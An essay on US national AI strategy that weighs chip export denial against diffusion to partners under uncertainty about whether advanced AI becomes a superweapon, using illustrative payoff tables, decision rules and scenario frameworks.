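# Hedging national AI strategy when advanced AI may be a superweapon or a general-purpose technology

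## The two possible worlds and the two strategies

Hedging, in national AI strategy, means choosing policies that hold up under more than one account of what advanced AI will become. The problem is sharpest for a state that controls a scarce ingredient of AI. The United States is now in that position with the specialized chips that train and run large AI models, because its companies design most of the leading chips and its export law applies to them even abroad. It has to decide whom to share them with and whom to refuse. If advanced AI works like a decisive weapon, sharing could give a rival lasting superiority. If it works like electricity, refusing could lose the United States customers and allies for little gain.

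Nobody knows which of these is right. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI laboratories think superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every field) could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers doubt it. He advises preparing for an uncertain distribution of AI power.

### Two accounts of what AI does to power

In a superweapon world, the first state to reach some level of AI gains a decisive and lasting military or political advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of this advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still work, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's power grid and other critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also negate those deterrents, for example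 by using AI to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defense that can stop any retaliation.

In their account, a state could gain such a monopoly by using AI to do AI research. Suppose one system does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. A state that starts this process a little before its rival could then pull far ahead, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the lead might last for years or indefinitely.

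They do not recommend racing for it. A rival that sees a monopoly coming has strong reason to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking the data centers, and they expect this threat to restrain the great powers much as nuclear retaliation does. They aim their proposed chip controls first at terrorists and small pariah states. So even people who take the superweapon seriously do not think that withholding chips from a great power would be enough, or that the power left behind would do nothing.

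In a general-purpose technology world, AI affects national power mainly through wide adoption over years, and no single breakthrough is decisive. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country gains power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than others do, regardless of who invented it. Scholars had long attributed the rise of great powers to leadership in the newest industries, such as textiles or chemicals. In the late twentieth century, Japan took large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers across more of its economy, and Japan did not overtake it.

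The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by looking at the technology itself. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to be profound but slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the reasoning. A new capability affects society through four stages: building the model, turning it into a product, teaching people to use it, and changing the organizations and laws around it. Each stage can only move so fast. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does.

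The two accounts disagree about self-improving AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would turn a small lead into a monopoly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so redesigning the system cannot remove them. Neither side has decisive evidence, because the superweapon is still hypothetical and earlier technologies such as electricity and computers could not do their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an impressive new model should not count against their view, nor a disappointing one for it, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Their view is therefore hard to test with benchmark scores, which are the most frequent new evidence.

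### Chips as the lever

Training and running an AI model both take large amounts of computing power, or "compute". Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and say that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms and data, which can cross borders as files. Few firms can make advanced chips, inspectors can count them, and customs officers can stop them, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat them like enriched uranium. Control over chips also matters if AI is a general-purpose technology, because a country that wants AI in every office needs chips to run it, and the number of chips limits how many AI systems can work at once. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters,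 measured by performance, at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%.

Critics say that compute is a poor proxy for danger. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) point to Ukraine, whose forces use models roughly one-thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a high-end data center chip. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers, which is also a job for a small specialized system. Gupta and Reddie object that governments regulate the quantity they can count and never define the harm they want to prevent, though they do not call compute irrelevant.

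This is a strong objection to the idea that chip controls keep AI weapons out of a rival's hands. It is much weaker against the superweapon argument, which concerns thousands of copies of a frontier model doing research around the clock, because running that many copies takes an enormous number of chips.

Another objection is that a compute advantage does not last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison with uranium because the core techniques are common knowledge and a determined state can match frontier capabilities within months. One reason states can catch up so quickly, according to Ball (2025) in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is that capabilities rapidly become cheaper. Algorithms become roughly 400% more efficient each year while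 computing gets cheaper, so a capability costs about a tenth as much after a year.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the lead that control over chips provides. Let R be the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's, and g the factor by which algorithms improve each year. The rival can then match the leader's present models after about ln R / ln g years. With Segal's shares R is 5, and with Ball's rate g is 4 or 5, which gives a lag of 12 to 14 months. The research group Epoch AI has measured a shorter lag between American and Chinese models since 2023, seven months on average. The exact number is unreliable because national totals are a poor guide to the size of any one training run, and a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and outputs. The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude. Control over chips gives a lead of months, perhaps a year, and that lead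 has to be continually renewed.

### Denying rivals, supplying partners

Compute denial means preventing a rival state from obtaining or using advanced AI chips. Partner diffusion means spreading one's own chips, cloud services and models among allies and undecided states. A government can do both at once because they have different targets, for example by refusing China and supplying Japan. Even so, people often present them as opposites, with denial as the policy for a world where advanced AI is a superweapon and diffusion as the policy for one where it is a general-purpose technology. An American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, tried to combine them worldwide by sorting countries into tiers.

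Problems arise when a chip or its use can pass from one group to the other, most obviously through partners. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and reroutes them to China. Each new partner adds a possible route, and each inspection meant to block that route makes the partnership less attractive.

Undecided states make this worse. Segal lists India and the Gulf states among the middle powers that want their own part of the AI supply chain so they can depend less on Washington and Beijing. Loose terms for such countries make leakage more likely, but strict terms give them a reason to turn to other suppliers. Gupta and Reddie also object that tiers are unfair because they ration access by a country's place in alliances and supply chains, regardless of the risk it has shown. In poorer countries, the result can look like enforced underdevelopment.

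Rented compute blurs the line further, since a customer can use a chip over a network without possessing it. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* described how Chinese companies could access chips they were unable to import, through global cloud providers or Chinese providers' overseas server farms. In December 2025 the US government also authorized sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for a share of the revenue. The two strategies conflict directly over such sales, because winning China as a market means supplying the compute that the other strategy aims to deny it.

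### What each mistake costs

If a government spreads AI technology freely and advanced AI turns out to be a superweapon, a rival may get exported chips through resale or rental, or thieves may copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it) from a poorly guarded data center abroad. The rival could then reach the decisive level of capability first, or soon enough afterwards to contest the government's lead. Recalling the chips later would not undo this, because the advantage comes from arriving early.

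If AI is a general-purpose technology, a strategy of denial does its damage slowly. Chipmakers lose sales that would have paid for the next generation of chips. Partners who resent the terms or fear being cut off turn to other suppliers. Segal warns that mistrust of American technology would slow its uptake around the world, and according to Ding's theory, uptake matters most.

The rival also adapts to denial. Facing US curbs on high-end chips, Chinese firms concentrated on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anyone can download these models, including the partners that diffusion is meant to win over. Denial also guarantees customers for the rival's own chipmakers. Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry well before the American controls, so the controls explain only part of its growth, and the industry is still immature. *Beijing's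 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists China's developing chip technology among the factors now holding back its AI labs.

The losses differ in reversibility as well as size. A government that denies too much can change course when it sees its market share fall, though the rival's new factories will remain. One that diffuses too much in a superweapon world may have no chance to correct the mistake. This is a reason to give the superweapon world more weight than its probability alone would justify. How much more depends on the decision rule and on whether denial would have held the rival back.

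A strategy can also be useful in the world it wasn't designed for. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* contrasts a future in which others copy AI advances quickly with one in which progress is slower and bottlenecks persist. Control over chips and data centers matters most in the slower future, where smaller states come to depend on whoever owns the infrastructure. When copying is fast, the country that integrates AI best gains the advantage. A state could therefore still benefit from holding the chips if AI is an ordinary, gradual technology, provided that it lets its partners use them.

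### Between the two worlds

AI may also turn out to be extraordinary in a few fields and ordinary in the rest. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is "normal". Kapoor and Narayanan read him as accepting their view of the economy but rejecting their view of the risks. They warn that mixing their world view with the superintelligence view can lead to inconsistency, but they also say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other.

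AI could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyber operations while productivity statistics barely move. A hospital has to buy products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can benefit from AI, but someone attacking the hospital has to do none of this, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the operators of critical infrastructure often leave known flaws unrepaired for years, sometimes decades.

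Chip denial is poorly suited to such a world. The same chip can search for software flaws or summarize insurance claims, and the ability to find flaws also spreads through open-weight models, which anyone can download. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports UK AI Security Institute measurements in which two leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that delay had been six to ten months. A few months is enough to repair some systems before attackers catch up, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defenses. Finding flaws on a large scale still takes a lot of computing, so denial keeps some value, but less than the comparison with uranium would suggest.

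As of late 2026 Chinese models remain behind American ones, by a margin that depends on the test. In April CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July a public ranking of text models placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But Kimi K3 was far behind at writing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though CAISI based its cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall performance gap at around 3%, a record low, but by the end of November Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to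 nine months behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, thinks the number of strong labs matters more, with dozens in China against three American champions. None of this settles which world we are in, because the size of the gap cannot show whether there is a threshold beyond which AI research speeds up sharply. The same gap would matter much more if there is one. With Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, if research sped up tenfold once the leader crossed the threshold, the leader would make almost six years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival crossed it too. A seven-month gap would hardly be noticeable if adoption takes decades.

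## How different decision rules choose between denial and diffusion

Even a government that knows how much harm each mistake could do needs a decision rule, a way of turning possible outcomes into a choice of strategy. The most familiar rule multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. To use it here, a government would need the probability that advanced AI will be a superweapon, which nobody can estimate reliably.

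### Deep uncertainty

In a 2012 RAND review of planning methods, Paul Davis distinguishes normal uncertainty from deep uncertainty. Under normal uncertainty, people understand how something works and how to value the outcomes, as when a poker player calculates the odds. Uncertainty is deep when people do not know with confidence which model describes the situation, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

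The choice between denial and diffusion has all three problems. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the model. Two officials who agreed on every fact could still disagree about values, such as how many lost customers and offended allies to accept for a lower chance of falling permanently behind a rival.

The probabilities are no more certain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, collects forecasts of when AI will match people at most work. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. In the same 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, though the two questions sound alike.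 Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Nobody has a track record on such forecasts, because none of the predicted dates has arrived.

These disagreements affect which policies people favor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to human-level AI. Those who thought it would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and found the technical uncertainty deep enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible, visions" of the security landscape. According to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, confident policy arguments rest on similar hidden assumptions. People who put frontier innovation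 first assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

### Testing strategies instead of predicting

RAND researchers argued about prediction long before AI became a security question. In the early 1980s, RAND was building detailed computer simulations of combat. When Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982, colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modelers to predict the war while the ships were still at sea. The modelers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the skeptics questioned how useful such insight could be.

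Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, in which analysts use a model they don't trust as a forecast to find out where a plan would break. They look for a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is best in none. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. In a conventional analysis, everyone must first agree on the assumptions, so anyone who dislikes the policy can attack the forecast. Robust Decision Making starts with the candidate strategies and works back to the assumptions each one depends on.

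Officials and analysts first frame the decision by listing the uncertainties they cannot control, the available policies, the measures of success and how these are related, usually in a computer model. For chip policy, the uncertainties might include how sharply AI research speeds up once AI does most of it, what share of exported chips reaches the rival, how fast the rival's own chipmakers improve, and how readily partners would switch suppliers. Success might mean leading the rival by a given number of months and holding a given share of the partners' computing market.

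Next, the analysts run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those uncertain factors. Each run shows what would happen under a particular set of assumptions and is not a forecast.

The third step is to find where each strategy fails. The government says what counts as failure, for instance a lead of less than six months, and an algorithm searches the runs for a few simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. It might find that conditional access mostly fails when more than a fifth of exported chips leak and AI research also speeds up sharply. (These figures are invented.)

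The government then compares trade-offs by asking how likely those failure conditions would have to be before another strategy became the better choice. This is easier than estimating a probability from scratch, because two people who would never agree on whether a danger has a 10% or a 25% chance may both be sure that it is below a threshold of 40%.

Finally, the analysts revise the strategy to fix its weak points and test it again. The revised version is often adaptive, with actions to take now, signs to watch for, and a prepared response if the signs appear.

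RAND researchers used the method early on to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they used it to generate 1,611 futures that fitted the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by as much as a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of the twenty-first century. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was low and companies adopted new technology without waiting for one another. In most other futures, taxes and subsidies together did better. When taxes alone did better, the margin was small, whereas the combination often did much better than taxes alone. The researchers then had an algorithm search for futures that would overturn this result, and it found none. They could recommend the combination without deciding which future was most likely.

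### One table, four rules

A much smaller example shows how the choice of rule matters. The illustrative payoffs below score how well a government that leads in AI would fare, with higher numbers being better.

| Strategy | Superweapon world | General-purpose technology world |
|---|---|---|
| Compute denial | 80 | 40 |
| Open diffusion | 10 | 90 |
| Conditional access | 60 | 75 |

Under open diffusion, the government lets its companies sell to almost anyone. Under conditional access, buyers get computing power on stated terms that the government can tighten or withdraw, for example because the chips stay in data centers it can reach. Denial scores below 100 in the superweapon world because the rival can still make some chips.

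Let p be the probability of the superweapon world. The expected value of a strategy is p times its payoff in that world plus (1 − p) times its payoff in the general-purpose world. This comes to 40 + 40p for denial, 90 − 80p for open diffusion and 75 − 15p for conditional access. Open diffusion is best when p is below 15/65, or about 0.23, denial is best when p is above 35/55, or about 0.64, and conditional access is best in between.

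That range is wide enough that some people who disagree about p should still choose the same policy. On these payoffs, an official who puts the chance of a superweapon at 25% and a colleague who puts it at 60% should both choose conditional access. If p might lie close to either threshold, it becomes worth spending resources to learn more before deciding.

The other common rules, maximin and minimax regret, don't use p. Maximin picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. Minimax regret picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a strategy falls short of the best one available in a given world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) formalizes this rule. If w(c, s) is the payoff of strategy c in world s, the regret of c in s is the highest payoff that any strategy achieves in s, minus w(c, s).

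| Strategy | Worst payoff | Regret, superweapon world | Regret, general-purpose technology world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute denial | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Open diffusion | 10 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Conditional access | 60 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Conditional access has the highest worst-case payoff, at 60, and the smallest maximum regret, at 20. Satisficing accepts any strategy that meets a minimum standard in both worlds. If that minimum is a payoff of 50, only conditional access qualifies.

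The rules won't always agree like this, because each leaves something out. Suppose open diffusion had a payoff of 9,000 in the general-purpose technology world instead of 90. Maximin would still select conditional access, because it doesn't count missed gains. Minimax regret would now select open diffusion, because any other strategy would forgo almost 9,000. The result of satisficing depends heavily on the minimum acceptable payoff. With a minimum of 40, denial also passes, and with a minimum of 65, no strategy does.

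Robust Decision Making does not prescribe any one of these rules. Analysts often count the futures in which a strategy's regret stays below some limit. This measure combines regret with satisficing and gives less weight to a single extreme case. A government should choose its measure when framing the decision, before seeing which strategy each measure would favor.

### When the compromise leaks

Conditional access did well because it kept most of the benefit of each extreme. Now suppose that partners resell chips, the rival rents computing through shell companies, and the terms still annoy honest customers, so the payoffs fall to 30 in the superweapon world and 65 in the general-purpose technology world.

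Conditional access no longer has the highest expected value at any p. Open diffusion is best when p is below about 0.42, and denial is best above that. At the crossover, both are worth about 57, while conditional access is worth only about 50. Maximin now favors denial, whose worst payoff is 40, compared with 30 for conditional access. No strategy has a payoff of at least 50 in both worlds. Denial and conditional access tie on minimax regret, each with a maximum regret of 50.

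A government that tossed a fair coin between denial and open diffusion would expect 45 points in the superweapon world and 65 in the general-purpose world. The leaky compromise matches the coin toss in the second world but does 15 points worse in the first. The original version, with 60 and 75, beat the coin toss in both. No sensible government would set its chip policy this way, but the comparison is a useful test of any compromise. A middle option is worth having only if it secures more of the two strategies' benefits than some weighted coin toss between them.

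Compromises can fail this test because partners face the paperwork and the fear of being cut off whether or not the access terms keep chips from the rival. A badly enforced scheme can therefore combine much of the resentment that denial causes with much of the leakage that diffusion allows. Whether conditional access is robust depends on how well it works, so its position between denial and diffusion isn't evidence that it is robust.

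### Assuming the worst

Many people would object that the first table's score of 10 is too mild for a superweapon world in which a rival gains lasting military superiority. If open diffusion instead scores −1,000 in that world and the other original payoffs stay the same, conditional access beats open diffusion once p exceeds 15/1,075, or about 1.4%. With these payoffs, even a government that put the probability of the superweapon world at 2% should refuse to sell chips freely.

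The huge loss is a reason not to diffuse openly, but it doesn't strengthen the case for denial over conditional access, which also avoids that loss. The payoffs of those two options haven't changed, so denial is still the better choice only if p is above 64%. The change therefore gives less support than it may seem to for *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025).

If "assume the worst" means acting as though the superweapon world were certain, denial is best, with a payoff of 80. If it means choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest, as maximin does, conditional access is best, because denial gets only 40 in the general-purpose technology world. Despite their paper's title, Chorev and Predd recommend neither. They recall how the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine overturned the plans of three American presidents,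 and want officials to be ready to adapt to a similar shock from AI. They also ask policymakers to judge competing AI strategies "with humility and caution", and policymakers can follow both pieces of advice without cutting off anyone's access to chips.

The case for denial gets stronger if conditional access can fail as badly as open diffusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the terms break down in the superweapon world and cause the same loss of 1,000. The expected payoff of conditional access in that world drops from 60 to −46, and denial becomes the best strategy once p passes about 22%. When the possible loss is this large, a moderate chance of leakage matters more than most disagreements about p. But smuggling or a strong domestic chip industry could also defeat denial.

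The worst-case argument can also justify too much. If the loss from open diffusion is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls from 1.4% to 0.15%, and larger losses push it toward zero. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a reason to be wary of the argument, since anyone can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a very unlikely catastrophe. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, and Sarma and colleagues add that the harms of too much caution are easier to underweight than a vivid disaster because they are diffuse and delayed.

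Losses in the general-purpose technology world can also be very large. Denial might drive undecided states to the rival's chips and models permanently, or turn a trade dispute into a military confrontation over chip factories. If denial has a value of −100 in that world instead of 40, it beats the original, well-enforced version of conditional access only if p exceeds about 90%. At −1,000, p has to exceed 98%. Losses on that scale seem less likely than in the superweapon world, because too much denial is usually easier to reverse than too little. But a government that considers extreme losses in the superweapon world should at least consider them in the general-purpose technology world too.

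Sarma and colleagues do accept worst-case reasoning for one class of measures. They think security policy should assume the earlier plausible dates for dangerous capabilities, because being caught unprepared is far worse than setting up a testing program too early. The argument works because testing programs are cheap and useful whether or not AI becomes a superweapon. It is much weaker for compute denial, which is expensive if AI never becomes one.

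### Invented payoffs

One objection to these calculations is that someone made up the numbers, so a government can choose payoffs that favor the policy it already wants, whether that is selling chips or refusing to sell them.

The objection is right about any single table. But a government that chooses without numbers is still judging how the outcomes compare, and a table opens that judgment to criticism. It also shows which numbers matter. If conditional access has a payoff of 75 in the general-purpose technology world, its superweapon payoff can fall from 60 to 31 before it is no longer best at any p. A critic who puts the superweapon payoff at 50 and one who puts it at 20 would therefore disagree about whether conditional access is ever best. They can then argue about how much leaks under the access terms, a question that evidence can help to answer.

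A more thorough approach is to vary all the numbers at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) does this for the related choice of whether a developer should withhold a powerful AI model or release its weights. It is the closest formal work to the problem of denial and diffusion, and it shows both the uses and the limits of this approach.

Commey observes that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use another country's model, but a hospital's security team usually can't. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time, called its rate. If sophisticated attackers have a higher rate than defenders, withholding gives the attackers an advantage in access. In Commey's illustrative baseline,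 attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years.

If a released model is worth q to a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, then after t years release has added q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, because by then the group might well have found a substitute anyway. With equal q and the baseline rates, release adds 0.50q for defenders after one year, 0.39q for sophisticated attackers, and almost the full q for opportunistic criminals, who had little prospect of a substitute. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better. That depends on how much harm the opportunists do, how well defenders use what they get, and how much it matters that nobody can recall published weights.

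He compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open release with built-in safeguards, and open release with minimal restrictions. Early access helps little if defenders are slow. In one of his examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year head start then has only an 11% chance of working, and an unlimited one has the same chance to the nearest percentage point.

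Commey then computed the best policy at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open release with safeguards won at 43.6% of them, early access for defenders at 31.3%, controlled access at 18.3% and minimally restricted release at 6.8%. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities. Even with thousands of cases, they depend on the ranges the analyst chooses for the inputs. When he narrowed every range, controlled access won at only 7.7% of the points. When he widened the ranges, it won at 32.3%, almost level with open release with safeguards. The direction of each input's effect is more reliable than the shares. Controlled access won more often when opportunistic misuse was severe, and less often when attackers could find substitutes quickly.

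Chips are easier to control than published weights, so the comparison has limits. Partner diffusion can therefore reach the intended users without arming everyone else, as long as leakage stays low. But Commey's question still applies. China has its own chip industry and money to spend on smuggling, while many smaller states have neither. Broad restrictions that treat them alike could delay those smaller states for longer than China.

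### Options nobody would choose

A more technical weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others, even if nobody would choose the new one. This happens because regret is measured against the best option in each world.

Suppose the original table also includes a fourth strategy, denial combined with sabotage of the rival's data centers. Its payoff is 150 in the superweapon world, where it stops the rival completely, and −20 in the other world, where it starts a pointless conflict. The best payoff in the superweapon world is now 150 instead of 80, so the largest regret of conditional access rises from 20 to 90, and that of denial from 50 to 70. Sabotage itself has a largest regret of 110. Denial is therefore now the minimax-regret choice, although the payoffs of denial and conditional access have not changed. An official who favored denial could get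 this result by insisting that sabotage be listed as an option, with no intention of carrying it out.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a new option provides real information. If sabotage would score 150, then conditional access does give up more than anyone had thought. This reply is reasonable only if the option is feasible. A government should therefore list only strategies it is willing and able to carry out, and check whether dropping any one of the losing strategies changes the winner. It can also compare the result with measures that don't depend on which other strategies are listed. In the example, conditional access still has the highest worst payoff and is still the only strategy that scores at least 50 in both worlds.

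### Policies that change the odds

Chip policy may affect which of the two worlds arrives, so the table is also partly wrong to treat them as fixed facts that the government doesn't know. Denial could widen the gap between the leader and everyone else, making a decisive advantage more likely. Denial could also convince the rival that it faces a superweapon program and must start its own. Diffusion could spread AI so evenly that no state gets far enough ahead to dominate.

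Even a small effect of strategy on p can reverse the ranking. On the original payoffs, if p is 30% whatever the government does, conditional access is worth 70.5 and open diffusion 66. If open diffusion would lower p to 20%, it is worth 74 and becomes the better choice. Someone who believed that open diffusion would help the rival reach a dangerous threshold sooner would instead assign it a higher p. Regret also becomes harder to interpret, because it compares strategies within the same world, while the choice of strategy now affects how likely each world is.

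Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about chip progress and became a schedule the whole industry worked to meet. If the governments of two great powers plan for a superweapon, their planning may bring one closer.

One remedy is to define the worlds by facts that policy can't alter, such as whether AI research speeds up sharply once AI systems do most of it. Everything that policy affects, including the rival's response, then goes into the payoffs. A full Robust Decision Making study would do this in its model, where each strategy can alter the rival's investment and the partners' loyalty over time. Analysts still have to assume how the rival would respond, but they can vary that assumption like any other.

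Game theory is better suited to this part of the problem because it treats the rival as a player with aims of its own. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China this way. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and possible preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. If this is right, a strategy of denial could be a sensible response to a superweapon race and also help to sustain it, which a table that treats the possible worlds as fixed cannot show.

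### The study nobody has published

No one has published a full Robust Decision Making study of compute denial against partner diffusion. Existing work covers parts of the problem. Commey examines the release of model weights, and Root examines strategic interaction between two states. RAND has published a mathematical model of whether to accelerate the development of human-level AI, which weighs the benefit of being first against risks such as loss of control and war between great powers. None of them tests chip export policies across thousands of futures, finds the conditions under which each policy fails, and revises the policies.

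Several authors have recommended the method for AI. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that planning around a forecast leads to gridlock when people disagree about the assumptions and to overconfidence when they agree. Mengesha applies the method to emergencies and proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios in advance. The Effective Altruism Forum series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces AI governance researchers to the method's computational tools.

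Research on AI strategy is far behind climate research. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 different model structures. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each structure, because scientists have usable probabilities for those. It then ranks policies by their largest regret across structures, because there is no consensus on how probable each structure is. Climate economists could do this because they already had competing models of the economy, the carbon cycle and climate damage to recombine. AI policy researchers have no comparable set of models linking a chip export to a rival's capabilities, and those capabilities to national power.

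A first study could be simpler, starting with three or four export policies and a basic model of how chips reach a rival through resale, rental and domestic production. It would have to include futures with and without a sharp speedup in AI research, but it could leave open how likely each is. Even a crude version could estimate how much leakage would make denial or open diffusion better than conditional access. Export officials could then compare that estimate with what their inspectors find.

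## Planning across several AI futures

A choice between a superweapon world and a general-purpose technology world leaves out how quickly a rival can copy an advance and whether the rival is trying to make it first. Both matter a great deal for chip policy. "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, offers a framework that includes them. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. This is the essay on hidden assumptions that the website Kritik Bakis later reposted.

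### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence that can keep improving itself, or to "bounded and jagged" AI. Bounded and jagged systems hit limits, at least for a while, and may excel at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgment or physical work. They also ask whether rivals can easily catch up by stealing a model's weights, finding ways to train on older chips, or using distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Catching up is hard if frontier capability depends on hardware, data and expertise that are difficult to reproduce. Finally, they ask whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption and planning to copy American breakthroughs once they appear.

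Two possible answers to each question make eight worlds. The table summarizes their advice on export controls and on spreading American AI abroad.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Export controls | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten as far as officials can enforce, at every layer of the chip supply chain | No advice, except to work with allies against evasion |
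| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | No direct advice; protect compute, weights and talent | Selective, with secure access for allies and partners |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time | Becomes the main contest if China has its own chips |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | No advice | Spread American systems before China fills the gap |
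| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Still valuable, but they must not hinder deployment abroad | Spread American and allied systems quickly |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | No direct advice; keep critical elements at home | Welcome partners, with safety ahead of speed |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, and in extreme cases harmful to diffusion | A core aim of foreign policy, with public finance and widely licensed models |
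| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | No advice | The main contest, as it was with 5G |

The case for denial is strongest in World One. If copying becomes easy and nothing else changes, the result is World Three, where that case is much weaker, although the stakes are still immense.

The benefit of denial depends on how long it delays the rival and on what each month of delay is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month is worth 10 points if superintelligence is possible and 1 point if it isn't, and that controls delay China by twelve months if catching up is hard and by one month if it is easy. Superintelligence is possible in Worlds One and Three, but catching up is hard in the first and easy in the second, so controls are worth 120 points in World One and 10 in World Three. They are worth 12 in World Five, where AI is bounded but hard to copy. Denial could therefore do slightly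 more good in World Five than in World Three, even though World Five has no superintelligence. This result is sensitive to the value of a month. Sullivan and Feldman note that arriving first matters even more if progress keeps compounding, and in that case one month might justify a great deal of effort.

Worlds Three and Five fit neither of the two simple worlds. In World Three, AI is powerful enough to be a superweapon, but nobody keeps the advantage for long. Sullivan and Feldman mainly advise preparing the country's networks, infrastructure and biological defenses for attack in this world, and cooperating even with China to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states. In World Five, AI doesn't become a superweapon, but it still makes sense to deny chips to China and to supply partners quickly.

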